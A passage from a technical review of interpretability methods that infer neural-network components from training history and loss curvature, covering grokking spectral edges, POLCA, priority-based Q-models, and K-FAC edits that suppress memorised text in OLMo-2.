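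Lin also studied networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Such networks often represent each number by waves of different frequencies and combine the waves to get the answer. In one network the eigenvectors fell into two blocks of 56, and both blocks matched waves that the trained network used. However, the first block matched even before training, because its match follows from the architecture and the input encoding. A match between gradients and a known feature is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the feature, and an untrained network is a useful control for this. Lin describes the results as correlational, since the study did not test whether changing the weights along these directions would change the model's behaviour.

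Static methods can also group examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score how much each connection contributes to the output on each example, cluster examples with similar scores, and search for a circuit in each cluster. To show why clustering is useful, they mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single circuit found from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness even when it combines two mechanisms.

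The same can happen within one task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit also work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses and test whether the circuit for one cluster does worse on the others. The same test would suit clusters of gradients, and would help separate examples that share a mechanism from those that share only a next token.

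### Finding patterns in recorded updates

All these methods can work from a single checkpoint. History-based methods look for similar patterns in the updates from an actual training run.

The forum post *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* describes a simple attempt with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its author saved the gradient at every training step in a matrix with one row per parameter and one column per step. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the directions that account for most of the matrix, and each singular value measures how much its direction contributes. In samples of 400 steps, an average of 92.5 directions had singular values of at least a tenth of the largest. The author had expected about 2,000, the total number of steps, if nothing interesting was happening.

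That comparison overstated the result, because a matrix with 400 columns has at most 400 nonzero singular values. The author did check that the sampled steps largely accounted for other steps too. A commenter pointed out that shrinking updates can produce a similar result even when they have nothing in common. If the n-th update has length 1/n and every update points in a new direction, only about ten directions pass the threshold.

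Another commenter reported a similar analysis of a network trained on modular addition. Five directions passed the threshold. One seemed to hold memorised answers, because the network did better on new problems without it. The other four were hard to interpret, even though researchers already understood the network's algorithm in detail. This suggests that the directions that account for most of the weights' movement need not explain the computation.

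In another early experiment, researchers looked for unusually large updates instead of common directions. They trained small three-layer language models, recorded how much each training example changed each weight, and kept the 1,000 largest changes at every step. They then looked for words that were unusually frequent in the examples behind a neuron's large changes. For one neuron, "war" was such a word. Ablating the neuron changed the model's prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the ablation, although the neuron's activations on that word had not stood out. The method linked about half of the neurons it selected to particular words. All of these neurons were in the last layer, and the researchers could not interpret the changes in the attention heads. Keeping only the largest changes would miss a component that forms through small changes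 to many weights.

### The spectral edge

A series of studies by Yongzhong Xu looks for directions that dominate the updates over a short stretch of training. Much of it concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and recorded every change to their attention weights, δₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁. For each window of 20 successive updates, Xu computed the Gram matrix

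Gᵢⱼ = δᵢ · δⱼ.

This matrix is similar to the table of gradient comparisons in Quanta Discovery from Gradients, with training steps in place of examples. It has one nonzero eigenvalue if all 20 updates point the same way, and 20 equal eigenvalues if the updates are perpendicular and equally long. The spectral edge is the small group of leading directions whose eigenvalues are distinctly larger than the rest.

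Xu's signature of grokking is a large fall in the difference between the second and third eigenvalues, which Xu interprets as the updates concentrating in fewer directions. It appeared in all 12 runs that grokked, where the difference shrank by a factor of 15 to 110, and in 1 of 24 control runs. The controls are less convincing because 18 of them did not use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, while all the grokking runs did. Of the six controls that used weight decay and still failed to grok, one showed the signature. The difference between the eigenvalues also falls if the updates only become shorter, since halving every update divides it by four.

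Xu next tested whether the leading directions correspond to familiar parts of the network. A direction confined to one attention head would have all its squared length in that head's weights, but the largest share in any one head was about 0.14, only slightly more than the 0.125 that an even spread over eight heads would give. Moving the weights along a leading direction also changed the activations across the equivalent of about 40 of the 128 available dimensions.

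For a third test, Xu trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features and listed the 20 features that each leading direction affected most. Pairs of leading directions shared no more of these features than random directions in weight space did. The shared features made up between 25% and 60% of all the features on a pair's two lists, compared with averages between 30% and 83% for random directions. Both ranges are far above the 2% or so expected from randomly chosen lists of features because of the way the autoencoder represents activations in general.

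Xu did find structure in which inputs the directions affected. For addition, the effects of the three leading directions varied with the sum in waves of almost the same frequency. This frequency accounted for up to 40% of the variation, compared with 2% if the variation were spread evenly across frequencies. Multiplication showed a similar pattern after a change of coordinates that turns multiplying into adding. For subtraction, the effects of the leading directions were no more concentrated than those of the others, and for x² + y² no simple set of waves described the effects. Xu concludes that the edge describes functions over inputs instead of parts of the network. Finding the pattern in even the two clear cases required knowing the right mathematical description in advance, and nobody has such a description for most of what a language model does.

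Language models also show a spectral edge. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, compared checkpoints 200 steps apart and found two leading directions in a 51-million-parameter model and three in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. These are too few to correspond one-to-one to the many skills a language model is learning at once. Their number also depends partly on how the model is trained. In the smaller model, it fell from two to one with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. In GPT-2, the ratio between neighbouring singular values at the edge tracked the loss on held-out text, with correlations above 0.82 in all eight groups of parameters examined. A signal this uniform is more useful for monitoring training as a whole than for finding a component. The study also reports changes in the gap before grokking, which would make it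 a possible early warning.

### Weight decay and movement without function

In a follow-up study, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) investigated what produces the leading direction. The optimiser, AdamW, makes each update from a gradient-based term and a weight decay term, −ηωθ, where η is the step size, ω the strength of weight decay and θ the weights. Xu measured how much each term contributed to the updates along the leading direction, in one network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested and another that translated commands such as "jump left twice" into actions (the SCAN benchmark).

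Before grokking, the gradient accounted for 98% of the movement along this direction in the bracket network and 89% in the SCAN network, measured by squared length. At grokking, its share fell to 5% and 0.2%, and weight decay accounted for the rest. In the SCAN network, weight decay remained dominant, and the direction carried almost no information about the task (R² of 0.04). In the bracket network, the gradient's share rose back to 87% late in training, and the direction kept much of its link to the task (R² of 0.80). The dominant direction can therefore lose its function after grokking, but does not always.

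The direction still seemed essential in one respect. Removing the two leading directions from the bracket network's attention weights cut accuracy by about 58 percentage points, while removing two random directions had no measurable effect. Yet moving the network's weights slightly along the direction changed almost nothing. Xu's explanation is that the network depends on where the direction points but not on how far along it the weights are.

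A simpler explanation may be that removing a direction dominated by weight decay deletes a substantial part of the attention weights. The weight-decay part of an update is proportional to the weights themselves, so the weights are likely to have a large component in such a direction, while a random direction among many thousands contains almost none of them. Shrinking the weights slightly could then be harmless even though deleting that part is not. Xu argues that size does not explain the result because the random controls removed the same number of dimensions, but they could still have removed much less weight. A fairer control would match the amount of weight removed.

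Suppose that all four weights in the four-weight network equal 5 and that weight decay removes 1% of each weight at every step. Once the network has learned both skills and its gradients are small, each update is close to (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05). Because all four weights move together, a method that groups them by their recorded updates would find one component instead of two. The gradients of individual examples would still separate the pairs.

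Researchers who want to infer function from shared movement should therefore first remove the weight-decay part of each update, which is easy with AdamW because its update is the sum of a weight-decay part and a gradient part. The gradient part is still an average over a batch of examples, and the optimiser rescales it and mixes it with earlier gradients, so weights can move together for reasons unrelated to a shared computation. After the bracket network grokked, Xu also continued training it without weight decay. Accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% with weight decay, so most of the later movement that weight decay caused was unnecessary for the computation the network had already learned.

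## Grouping examples whose loss falls at the same time

The average loss of a network usually falls smoothly during training, even when the network learns particular skills abruptly. Barez and colleagues report, for example, that the average loss shows only a small bump when induction heads form. Researchers can make the change obvious by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, which measures how much the extra text helps the network predict the next token. But they would choose that comparison only if they already suspected what the network was learning, whereas they can record each example's loss separately without having to guess.

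Suppose that a dataset has five equally large groups of examples and that each group needs a different skill. The loss of each group follows an S-shaped curve,

loss = 1 / (1 + e^(4(t − τ))),

where t is the time in thousands of steps and τ is the time at which the loss is halfway down. The network learns the five skills at τ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average |
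|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Each group's loss falls from 0.98 to 0.02 within 2,000 steps, but the average loss across groups falls at a nearly constant rate for most of the run. If the time between learning one skill and the next grew during training, the average would gradually flatten, as the loss curves of language models do.

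In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network learning to imitate another network with many neurons picks up each neuron abruptly. It learns the neurons at such different times that the total loss follows a smooth power law.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-curve to the loss of each token in a validation set. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss. When they aligned the curves at their midpoints, the drops had similar shapes, so tokens differed mainly in when the model learned them. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. Frequent tokens tended to come first, and tokens that depend on a long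 stretch of earlier text came later. In the examples they compared across three runs with different random seeds, each token improved at about the same time in every run, which suggests that the timing is not mainly due to chance. However, an S-curve has only one drop, so these fits cannot show whether the model learned a token in two stages.

### What shared timing can and cannot separate

If the loss on many examples falls at the same time, those examples may all depend on a computation that the network has just learned. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, an ICLR blog post, illustrates a simple way to use this. It trains a small transformer on addition modulo 113, records the loss on a fixed set of examples at each checkpoint, and applies principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the losses vary together. A network that learned half of its examples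 first and the other half later would show two such patterns. The modular addition network's path through these patterns changed direction when it began to generalise, although the average loss on new examples already made that moment obvious.

Examples whose loss falls at the same time don't always rely on the same computation, and timing is harder to interpret when one example needs several skills. To find the tens digit of 47 + 38, a network has to add 4 and 3 and also carry a 1 from 7 + 8. If it learns to carry after it learns to add the digits, the loss on this example falls twice, and its curve may not match those of examples that need only one of the skills. Timing also can't separate two unrelated skills that a network learns at once, because the loss then falls together on all the examples that need either skill. More frequent checkpoints would help only if the two skills formed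 at slightly different times.

### POLCA

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra, ICLR 2026) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate such cases. POLCA splits each change in an example's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

The researchers first choose a set of directions in weight space. At each of a series of checkpoints, they add the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian after the earlier directions have been removed from it. They expect such directions to be meaningful because the gradients of different examples vary strongly along them. Some sharply curved directions only reflect weights bouncing back and forth, so the researchers discard any direction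 along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run.

Next, they work out how much of each example's change in loss came from movement along each direction. If the weights move by Δθ between two checkpoints, they move by b·Δθ along a direction b of length 1. The slope of the example's loss in that direction is b·g, where g is the example's gradient. POLCA attributes to this direction a loss change of

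(b·g)(b·Δθ) + ½λ(b·Δθ)²,

where λ is the curvature of the example's loss along b. Computing λ for every example would be expensive, so the researchers estimate it from the average curvature and from how much the example's gradient changed between the checkpoints. Leaving out the curvature term made little difference to their results.

Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along b₁ and by 0.2 along b₂, and an example's loss has a slope of −3 along b₁ and 1 along b₂. Ignoring curvature, the movement along b₁ lowers the loss by 0.3 and the movement along b₂ raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss falls by only 0.1, which hides most of the improvement along b₁.

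Adding up these changes over the run gives each example one curve per direction. For each direction, the researchers drop the examples whose curves rise overall and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave unusual curves out of every cluster. An example that needs two skills can then belong to different clusters in different directions. This clustering can also separate two skills that form at the same time, if learning them moves the weights in different directions.

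### Finding carries in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They took the task from Skill-It, a study that uses dependencies between skills to choose training data. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums and labelled each digit with its position and whether it received a carry.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, which the network learned at different times, but it did not recover carrying. Only 51% of the digits in the best cluster received a carry, compared with nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits in random sums. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best cluster received a carry, and that cluster contained 74% of the carries that HDBSCAN had not labeled as outliers.

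The researchers also counted hidden breakthroughs. They called a cluster's breakthrough hidden if the sharpest bend in each of its curves came, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out. They compared POLCA with ordinary loss curves, an older method that attributes changes in loss to individual weights, and versions of POLCA that use other directions.

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in best cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
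|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Clustering along random directions found the examples with carries almost as well as clustering along directions of high curvature. A random direction in the space of 9 million weights is unlikely to be specific to carrying. Examples with carries probably have similar gradients, so their losses have similar slopes along almost any direction. The clusters are therefore better evidence about which examples belong together than about where in the network the computation happens.

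The choice of direction mattered more for late breakthroughs, which almost never appeared along random directions. But even a gradual curve has a point where it bends most sharply, so this measure shows when a change happened, but not that it was sudden.

The 97% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used their labels to pick the best cluster from up to 50 directions and chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. Someone without labels would have to inspect many clusters to notice the one about carrying. That search may not take long, though, because the second direction already produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits received a carry.

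### Grammatical patterns in Wikipedia

For a test on natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer, 40-million-parameter transformer on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. They discarded four of 30 directions because movement along them raised the average loss. They then automatically labeled the clusters in the other 26 by the parts of speech of the token to be predicted and each of the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at one of these four positions.

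By this standard, 22 of the 26 directions had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster involved predicting "to" or "from" after the opening clause of a sentence. Movement along another direction tended to lower the loss on appositive noun phrases (as in "Oslo, the capital") while raising it on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, or the reverse. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

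These results are harder to judge than those for addition because nobody knows which skills the model learned. The labelling rule is also lenient. Nouns are so common that a cluster might reach 70% nouns at one of the four positions without representing a skill. Comparing the clusters with random groups of tokens would show how often this happens. But the rule also misses any skill that parts of speech cannot describe. In both experiments, the researchers compared the clusters with labels but did not move the weights along a direction to check whether the corresponding skill changed.

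POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints. The researchers recorded losses every 20 steps for addition and every 200 for Wikipedia, whereas the evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. They expect larger models to require fewer checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find than Hessian eigenvectors. This would leave less information for the clustering.

### Why some computations form before others

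In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) try to predict the order in which a network learns its computations. They build on the hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues that networks learn in discrete quanta, and they assume that each example either needs a given computation or does not.

Their starting point is how much a training step on all the data helps one example. Let gₓ be the gradient of example x and g the average gradient over all examples. A small step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, which lowers the loss on x by approximately

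P(x) = η gₓ·g.

The priority of an example x is the learning rate η times the average dot product between its gradient gₓ and the gradients of all examples, including x. TracIn uses the same kind of dot product.

In the four-weight network used earlier to illustrate gradient clustering, three examples had the gradients (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1). Their average is (1, 1, 1, ⅓), so the priority of the example with gradient (2, 1, 0, 0) is 3η. The example with gradient (1, 2, 0, 0) contributes 4η/3 of this, because training on it changes weights that affect the loss on both examples. The example with gradient (0, 0, 3, 1) contributes nothing.

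Examples that need the same missing computation therefore help one another. Suppose that a share p of all examples needs it, and that moving the weights in a direction v would build it. Let s be the average rate at which movement along v lowers the loss on these examples. If the other examples neither help nor hinder, each step moves the weights by about ηps along v. If the computation becomes reliable after a distance d, it takes about

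T = d / (ηps) = κ / (ηp), where κ = d/s,

steps to form. Minniti and colleagues call p the demand for the computation and κ its conditional complexity. Complexity is conditional because both d and s depend on what the network can already do. Their example is x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but easier for a network that can already square numbers, since it can square x three times.

Among the computations whose prerequisites are in place, the network should next learn the one with the highest p/κ, which may not be the most common one. For example, if 10% of examples need a computation with a κ of 5 and 2% need one with a κ of 0.5, their learning times are proportional to 50 and 25, so the network learns the rarer one first.

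This account is hard to test because κ is hard to measure independently. If a rare computation forms before a common one, a researcher can always conclude that the rare one was simpler. The prediction can be falsified only when the computations are equally complex or when their complexity is estimated separately.

Minniti and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task made up of 64 equally complex functions, each of which checks whether two particular bits in a long string differ. Some functions came up much more often in training than others. The network learned each function abruptly, but the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall for a single function. The network tended to learn more frequent functions earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats, with new random seeds or different frequencies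 for the functions, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Frequency clearly matters, but it leaves much of the learning order unexplained even when the functions are formally equally complex.

They also tested tasks that combine two simpler functions with a NAND operation, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits for a network that can compute neither input, 0.5 for one that can compute one of them, and 0 for one that can compute both. In one run, a network learned one input at about step 750 and the other at about step 12,550, and its loss stayed near 0.5 for most of the steps between. A task that requires two skills should produce this staircase. But the researchers note that a loss matching the staircase does not prove that the network computes the task from those same two parts.

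### Recovering a working model from checkpoints

Minniti and colleagues then tried to extract the computations of an ordinary transformer from its training history. They trained a tiny three-layer model to write out the English names of 300 numbers with up to six digits, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. Every training step used all 300 numbers, so the average gradient g in the formula for priority was exact.

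They treated each predicted word as a separate event and computed its priority in each layer between successive checkpoints. For each layer, this gives a table P(e, t) with one row for each event e and one column for each interval t. They approximated the table as

P(e, t) ≈ Σ a_q(e) ρ_q(t).

Each factor q has a list a_q of zeros and ones that marks which events it helps, and a nonnegative curve ρ_q that shows when and how much it helps them. An event may belong to several factors, so this method, like POLCA, allows one prediction to depend on several skills.

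The procedure finds one factor at a time, alternating between two steps until the factor stops changing. The first step keeps the curve fixed and includes an event in the factor if subtracting the curve from the event's row brings the row closer to zero. The second step keeps the list of events fixed and sets the curve to the average of their rows, with negative values set to zero. The procedure then subtracts the factor from the table and finds the next one. It stops when the next factor would explain less than 3% of the squared priorities in that layer.

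This produced 13 factors. Three formed almost entirely in the first recorded interval, and the rest formed mostly between steps 250 and 1,500. The average of their curves had a correlation of 0.99 with the improvement in loss on new numbers, but much of this agreement follows from the definition of priority, which is itself an estimate of how much the loss falls.

The factors describe which predictions improved and when, but they don't specify any values inside the network. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network, which they call a Q-model, to reproduce what each layer of the transformer contributed at 200 checkpoints. The Q-model has one gate for each factor. Each gate learns to open for the events on its factor's list, and controls three "writers" that can each add a fixed vector to the network's internal state.

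The finished Q-model has 35.7% as many parameters as the transformer. When both received the correct preceding words, they predicted the same next word 84.7% of the time. They differed more when they wrote whole names unaided. The transformer got 70.3% of new numbers completely right, and the Q-model got 45.7%.

To find out what the parts of the Q-model do, Minniti and colleagues matched each one with a simple description, such as "the previous word was *hundred*", and tested the description on new events. They scored each description with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the description covers most of the events on which the part is active and few others. Of the 39 writers, 23 scored above 0.7, but their test was easier because it counted only events for which the writer's gate was open. Only 6 of the 13 gates reached 0.7, and some of their best descriptions were odd combinations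 such as "termination or a six-digit input". The gates' weaker result matters because they come from the training history, while the writers come from the later fitting.

The factors also missed much of the information about priority, explaining 45% to 53% of the squared priorities in each layer on new events. Singular value decomposition with the same number of components explained 75% to 79%, because it allows negative values and partial membership. The factors cannot represent negative priority, which made up about a fifth of the total and means that training was making the prediction worse at that moment.

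The order in which the factors formed was consistent with the theory. The researchers estimated how many groups of MLP weights were involved in learning each factor and used this as a rough measure of its complexity. The rank correlation between learning time and demand divided by estimated complexity was between −0.74 and −0.78 for three versions of the factorisation. All three versions come from one training run, so they are not independent confirmation.

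No writer responded reliably to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues therefore wrote a program for naming numbers, turned it into a Q-model with 20 computations, and trained a new ten-layer transformer both to predict the right words and to match the Q-model's internal messages. The new transformer named 94.7% of numbers entirely correctly, compared with 84.9% for the same transformer trained without the extra target. On numbers with zeros in the middle, the figures were 89.0% and 61.7%. The researchers have not yet ruled out that scrambled targets would also help. Because the computations in this experiment came from a program that people wrote, the improvement is not evidence that the factors from training history are correct.

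Number naming follows a short set of known rules, and Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the approach on natural language or large models. They also have not yet shown that another training run would produce the same factors. Deleting the four connections between factors in the Q-model lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the Q-model uses them. Finding out whether the original transformer has corresponding connections would require intervening on the transformer itself.

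### Learning that does not lower the loss

POLCA and the priority method depend on changes in loss, so they can miss a computation that is useful only in combination with another. In the NAND task, information about one input was enough to lower the loss from 0.81 to 0.5 bits. If the task had been to output whether the two inputs differ, information about one of them would not have helped. The loss would have stayed at 1 bit until the network had information about both, then dropped once, even though the network had learned two computations.

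*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses probes to show that networks had learned intermediate steps of an algorithm before the loss on the task began to fall. Ablations showed that individual steps were necessary for the final performance. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a simplified network with one hidden layer identifies exactly which directions in its input matter while its loss remains within 1% of the starting value.

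Gradient descent changes weights only where the loss has some slope, so even these computations may leave a faint trace in the priorities. But a method that keeps only the largest patterns would probably discard that trace and date the whole group to when the last computation formed. Finding the earlier ones requires examining the inside of the network at checkpoints where the loss doesn't noticeably fall.

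## Using loss curvature to find the weights that matter together

Researchers can use curvature to examine a checkpoint at which the loss has almost stopped falling. If the network relies on a computation, changing the weights that perform it makes the predictions worse and raises the loss. Changes that don't affect the predictions leave the loss the same. Researchers could therefore look for components by measuring how steeply different changes to the weights raise the loss.

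The changes that matter usually involve several weights at once. Changes that would each raise the loss on their own can cancel out, as with the ReLU neuron whose incoming weights double while its outgoing weights halve. Looking at one weight at a time would miss this cancellation.

### The Hessian and the Fisher matrix

The Hessian is a matrix whose entry for parameters i and j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, the rate at which moving one parameter changes the slope of the loss along the other. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space. If v is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue h, moving a distance t along v from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ht². When the weights move along several eigenvectors at once, these increases add up, which makes eigenvectors natural candidates for components. The loss rises fastest along those with large eigenvalues.

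The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the predictions. It is

F = E[s sᵀ], where s = ∇ log p(y|x)

and y is an output drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities for the input x. A small change δ to the weights moves the predictions by about ½δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The Fisher matrix equals the Hessian when the predicted probabilities match the data. It has no negative eigenvalues and requires no labels.

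The four-weight network from the discussion of gradient clustering shows what the eigenvectors can reveal. If its gradients (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1) serve as the sample of s, the Fisher matrix has these eigenvectors (before scaling them to length 1):

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3, 1) | 3.33 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.33 |
| (0, 0, 1, −3) | 0 |

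The top two eigenvectors correspond to the two skills, and the last is a direction that affects none of the examples.

This works because the two skills use different weights. Suppose instead that a network with two weights has one skill with the gradient (1, 0) and another with (1, 1). The eigenvectors are then about (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). Neither matches a skill, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and components that share weights usually are not.

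### Kronecker-factored curvature

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the problem manageable by treating each weight matrix separately and splitting its Fisher matrix into two small factors. The factors come from the two parts of the gradient exᵀ, the matrix's input x and its output gradient e. K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix for a weight matrix W as

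F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[eeᵀ] and A = E[xxᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. The approximation treats the inputs and the output gradients as independent. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, it replaces a trillion curvature entries with two million.

The eigenvectors are then easy to find. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue a, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue b, then uvᵀ is a direction in weight space with curvature ab. This rank-one matrix reads from v and writes to u, like the subcomponents in stochastic parameter decomposition. But K-FAC gets its directions from averages over data and does not test whether each one can be removed.

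### Memorised text and general abilities

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) used these directions to separate the recitation of memorised text from more general abilities. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights stop the model from reproducing it. One might therefore expect memorisation to occupy the directions with the highest curvature.

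A direction in weight space can have low average curvature because few examples use it, even if it is essential to those few. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every example. The first has the higher curvature on the one example that uses it, but its average is only 0.01, compared with 1 for the second.

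Merullo and colleagues collected K-FAC statistics from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. In one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, memorised text activated the lower half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

The researchers then edited two of the MLP matrices in each of three late layers. They rewrote each matrix as a sum of K-FAC directions, kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They compared this with an edit based on the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weights and with BalancedSubnet, which is given a list of texts to forget and learns which individual weights to remove. They tested how often each model exactly reproduced passages from its training data and well-known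 quotations that it had memorised, and used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, to measure the damage to ordinary predictions.

| Edit to the 7-billion-parameter model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

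The K-FAC edit suppressed quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which had not been given those quotations. But the SVD edit did almost as well using only the weights, so these results are weak evidence that curvature is needed. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, which reproduced 28% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 40% after the SVD edit. The K-FAC edit itself needs no list of memorised texts, although the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

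The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, 74% to 86% on questions that required it to recall facts, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, the model wrote the same reasoning as before, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

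Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its images. Nothing in these images predicts their labels, so the classifier could only memorise them. Editing its first and last MLPs lowered the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of these images for which it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit removed as much memorisation but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%).

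These experiments separate broad classes of weights, not individual components. The deleted directions probably served many unrelated passages, facts and calculations. The researchers could not tell whether arithmetic got worse because the model had memorised sums or because it uses a precise mechanism that few texts require. They do not claim to have erased the memorised material, which may return with further training.

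### Local loss landscape decomposition

Finding individual components requires analyzing examples separately instead of averaging over them. Matena and Raffel did this in 2023 by decomposing a Fisher matrix for each example. Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman and colleagues tested on small networks with known mechanisms, uses a gradient for each example instead. It assumes that if the loss over a whole dataset is flat in many directions, the loss on any one example should be flat in many more, because that example uses only some of the network's computations.

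L3D learns two matrices from these gradients. The first, V_in, converts a gradient g into one coefficient for each candidate direction. L3D keeps the largest tenth of the coefficients in a batch and sets the others to zero. The second matrix, V_out, tries to rebuild g from the coefficients that remain. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce

‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖,

where ĝ is the rebuilt gradient. The columns of V_out are the directions that L3D proposes as components. They do not have to be perpendicular, so L3D could in principle find both (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the two-weight network. To save memory, it also restricts the directions to low rank.

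For the five-feature network, L3D's reconstruction error was 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active at once. The error was 6.4% for the network that computed weighted sums of ten inputs and 32% for the one that squared five inputs. The last figure is high partly because L3D had five directions and kept only a tenth of the coefficients, so it could use just half a direction per example on average.

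Chrisman and colleagues also built a task with larger components, using 30 inputs in six groups of five. The inputs in each group were active or inactive together. Given eight directions, L3D assigned one to each group and left two unused. Without the spare directions, training often got stuck. Each group's computation should have a rank of 5, but directions of rank 1 described the gradients almost as well. L3D could therefore identify which inputs belonged to a component, but not how complex the component was.

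In the network that squared five inputs, L3D found directions for single inputs even when the number of directions didn't match the number of inputs. It missed two of the inputs when the researchers allowed only three directions, but with 15, each direction in use still served a single input. This is encouraging because features in sparse autoencoders often split when the dictionary grows. In one block of an image classifier, however, 40% of the directions went unused and many of the others were hard to interpret.

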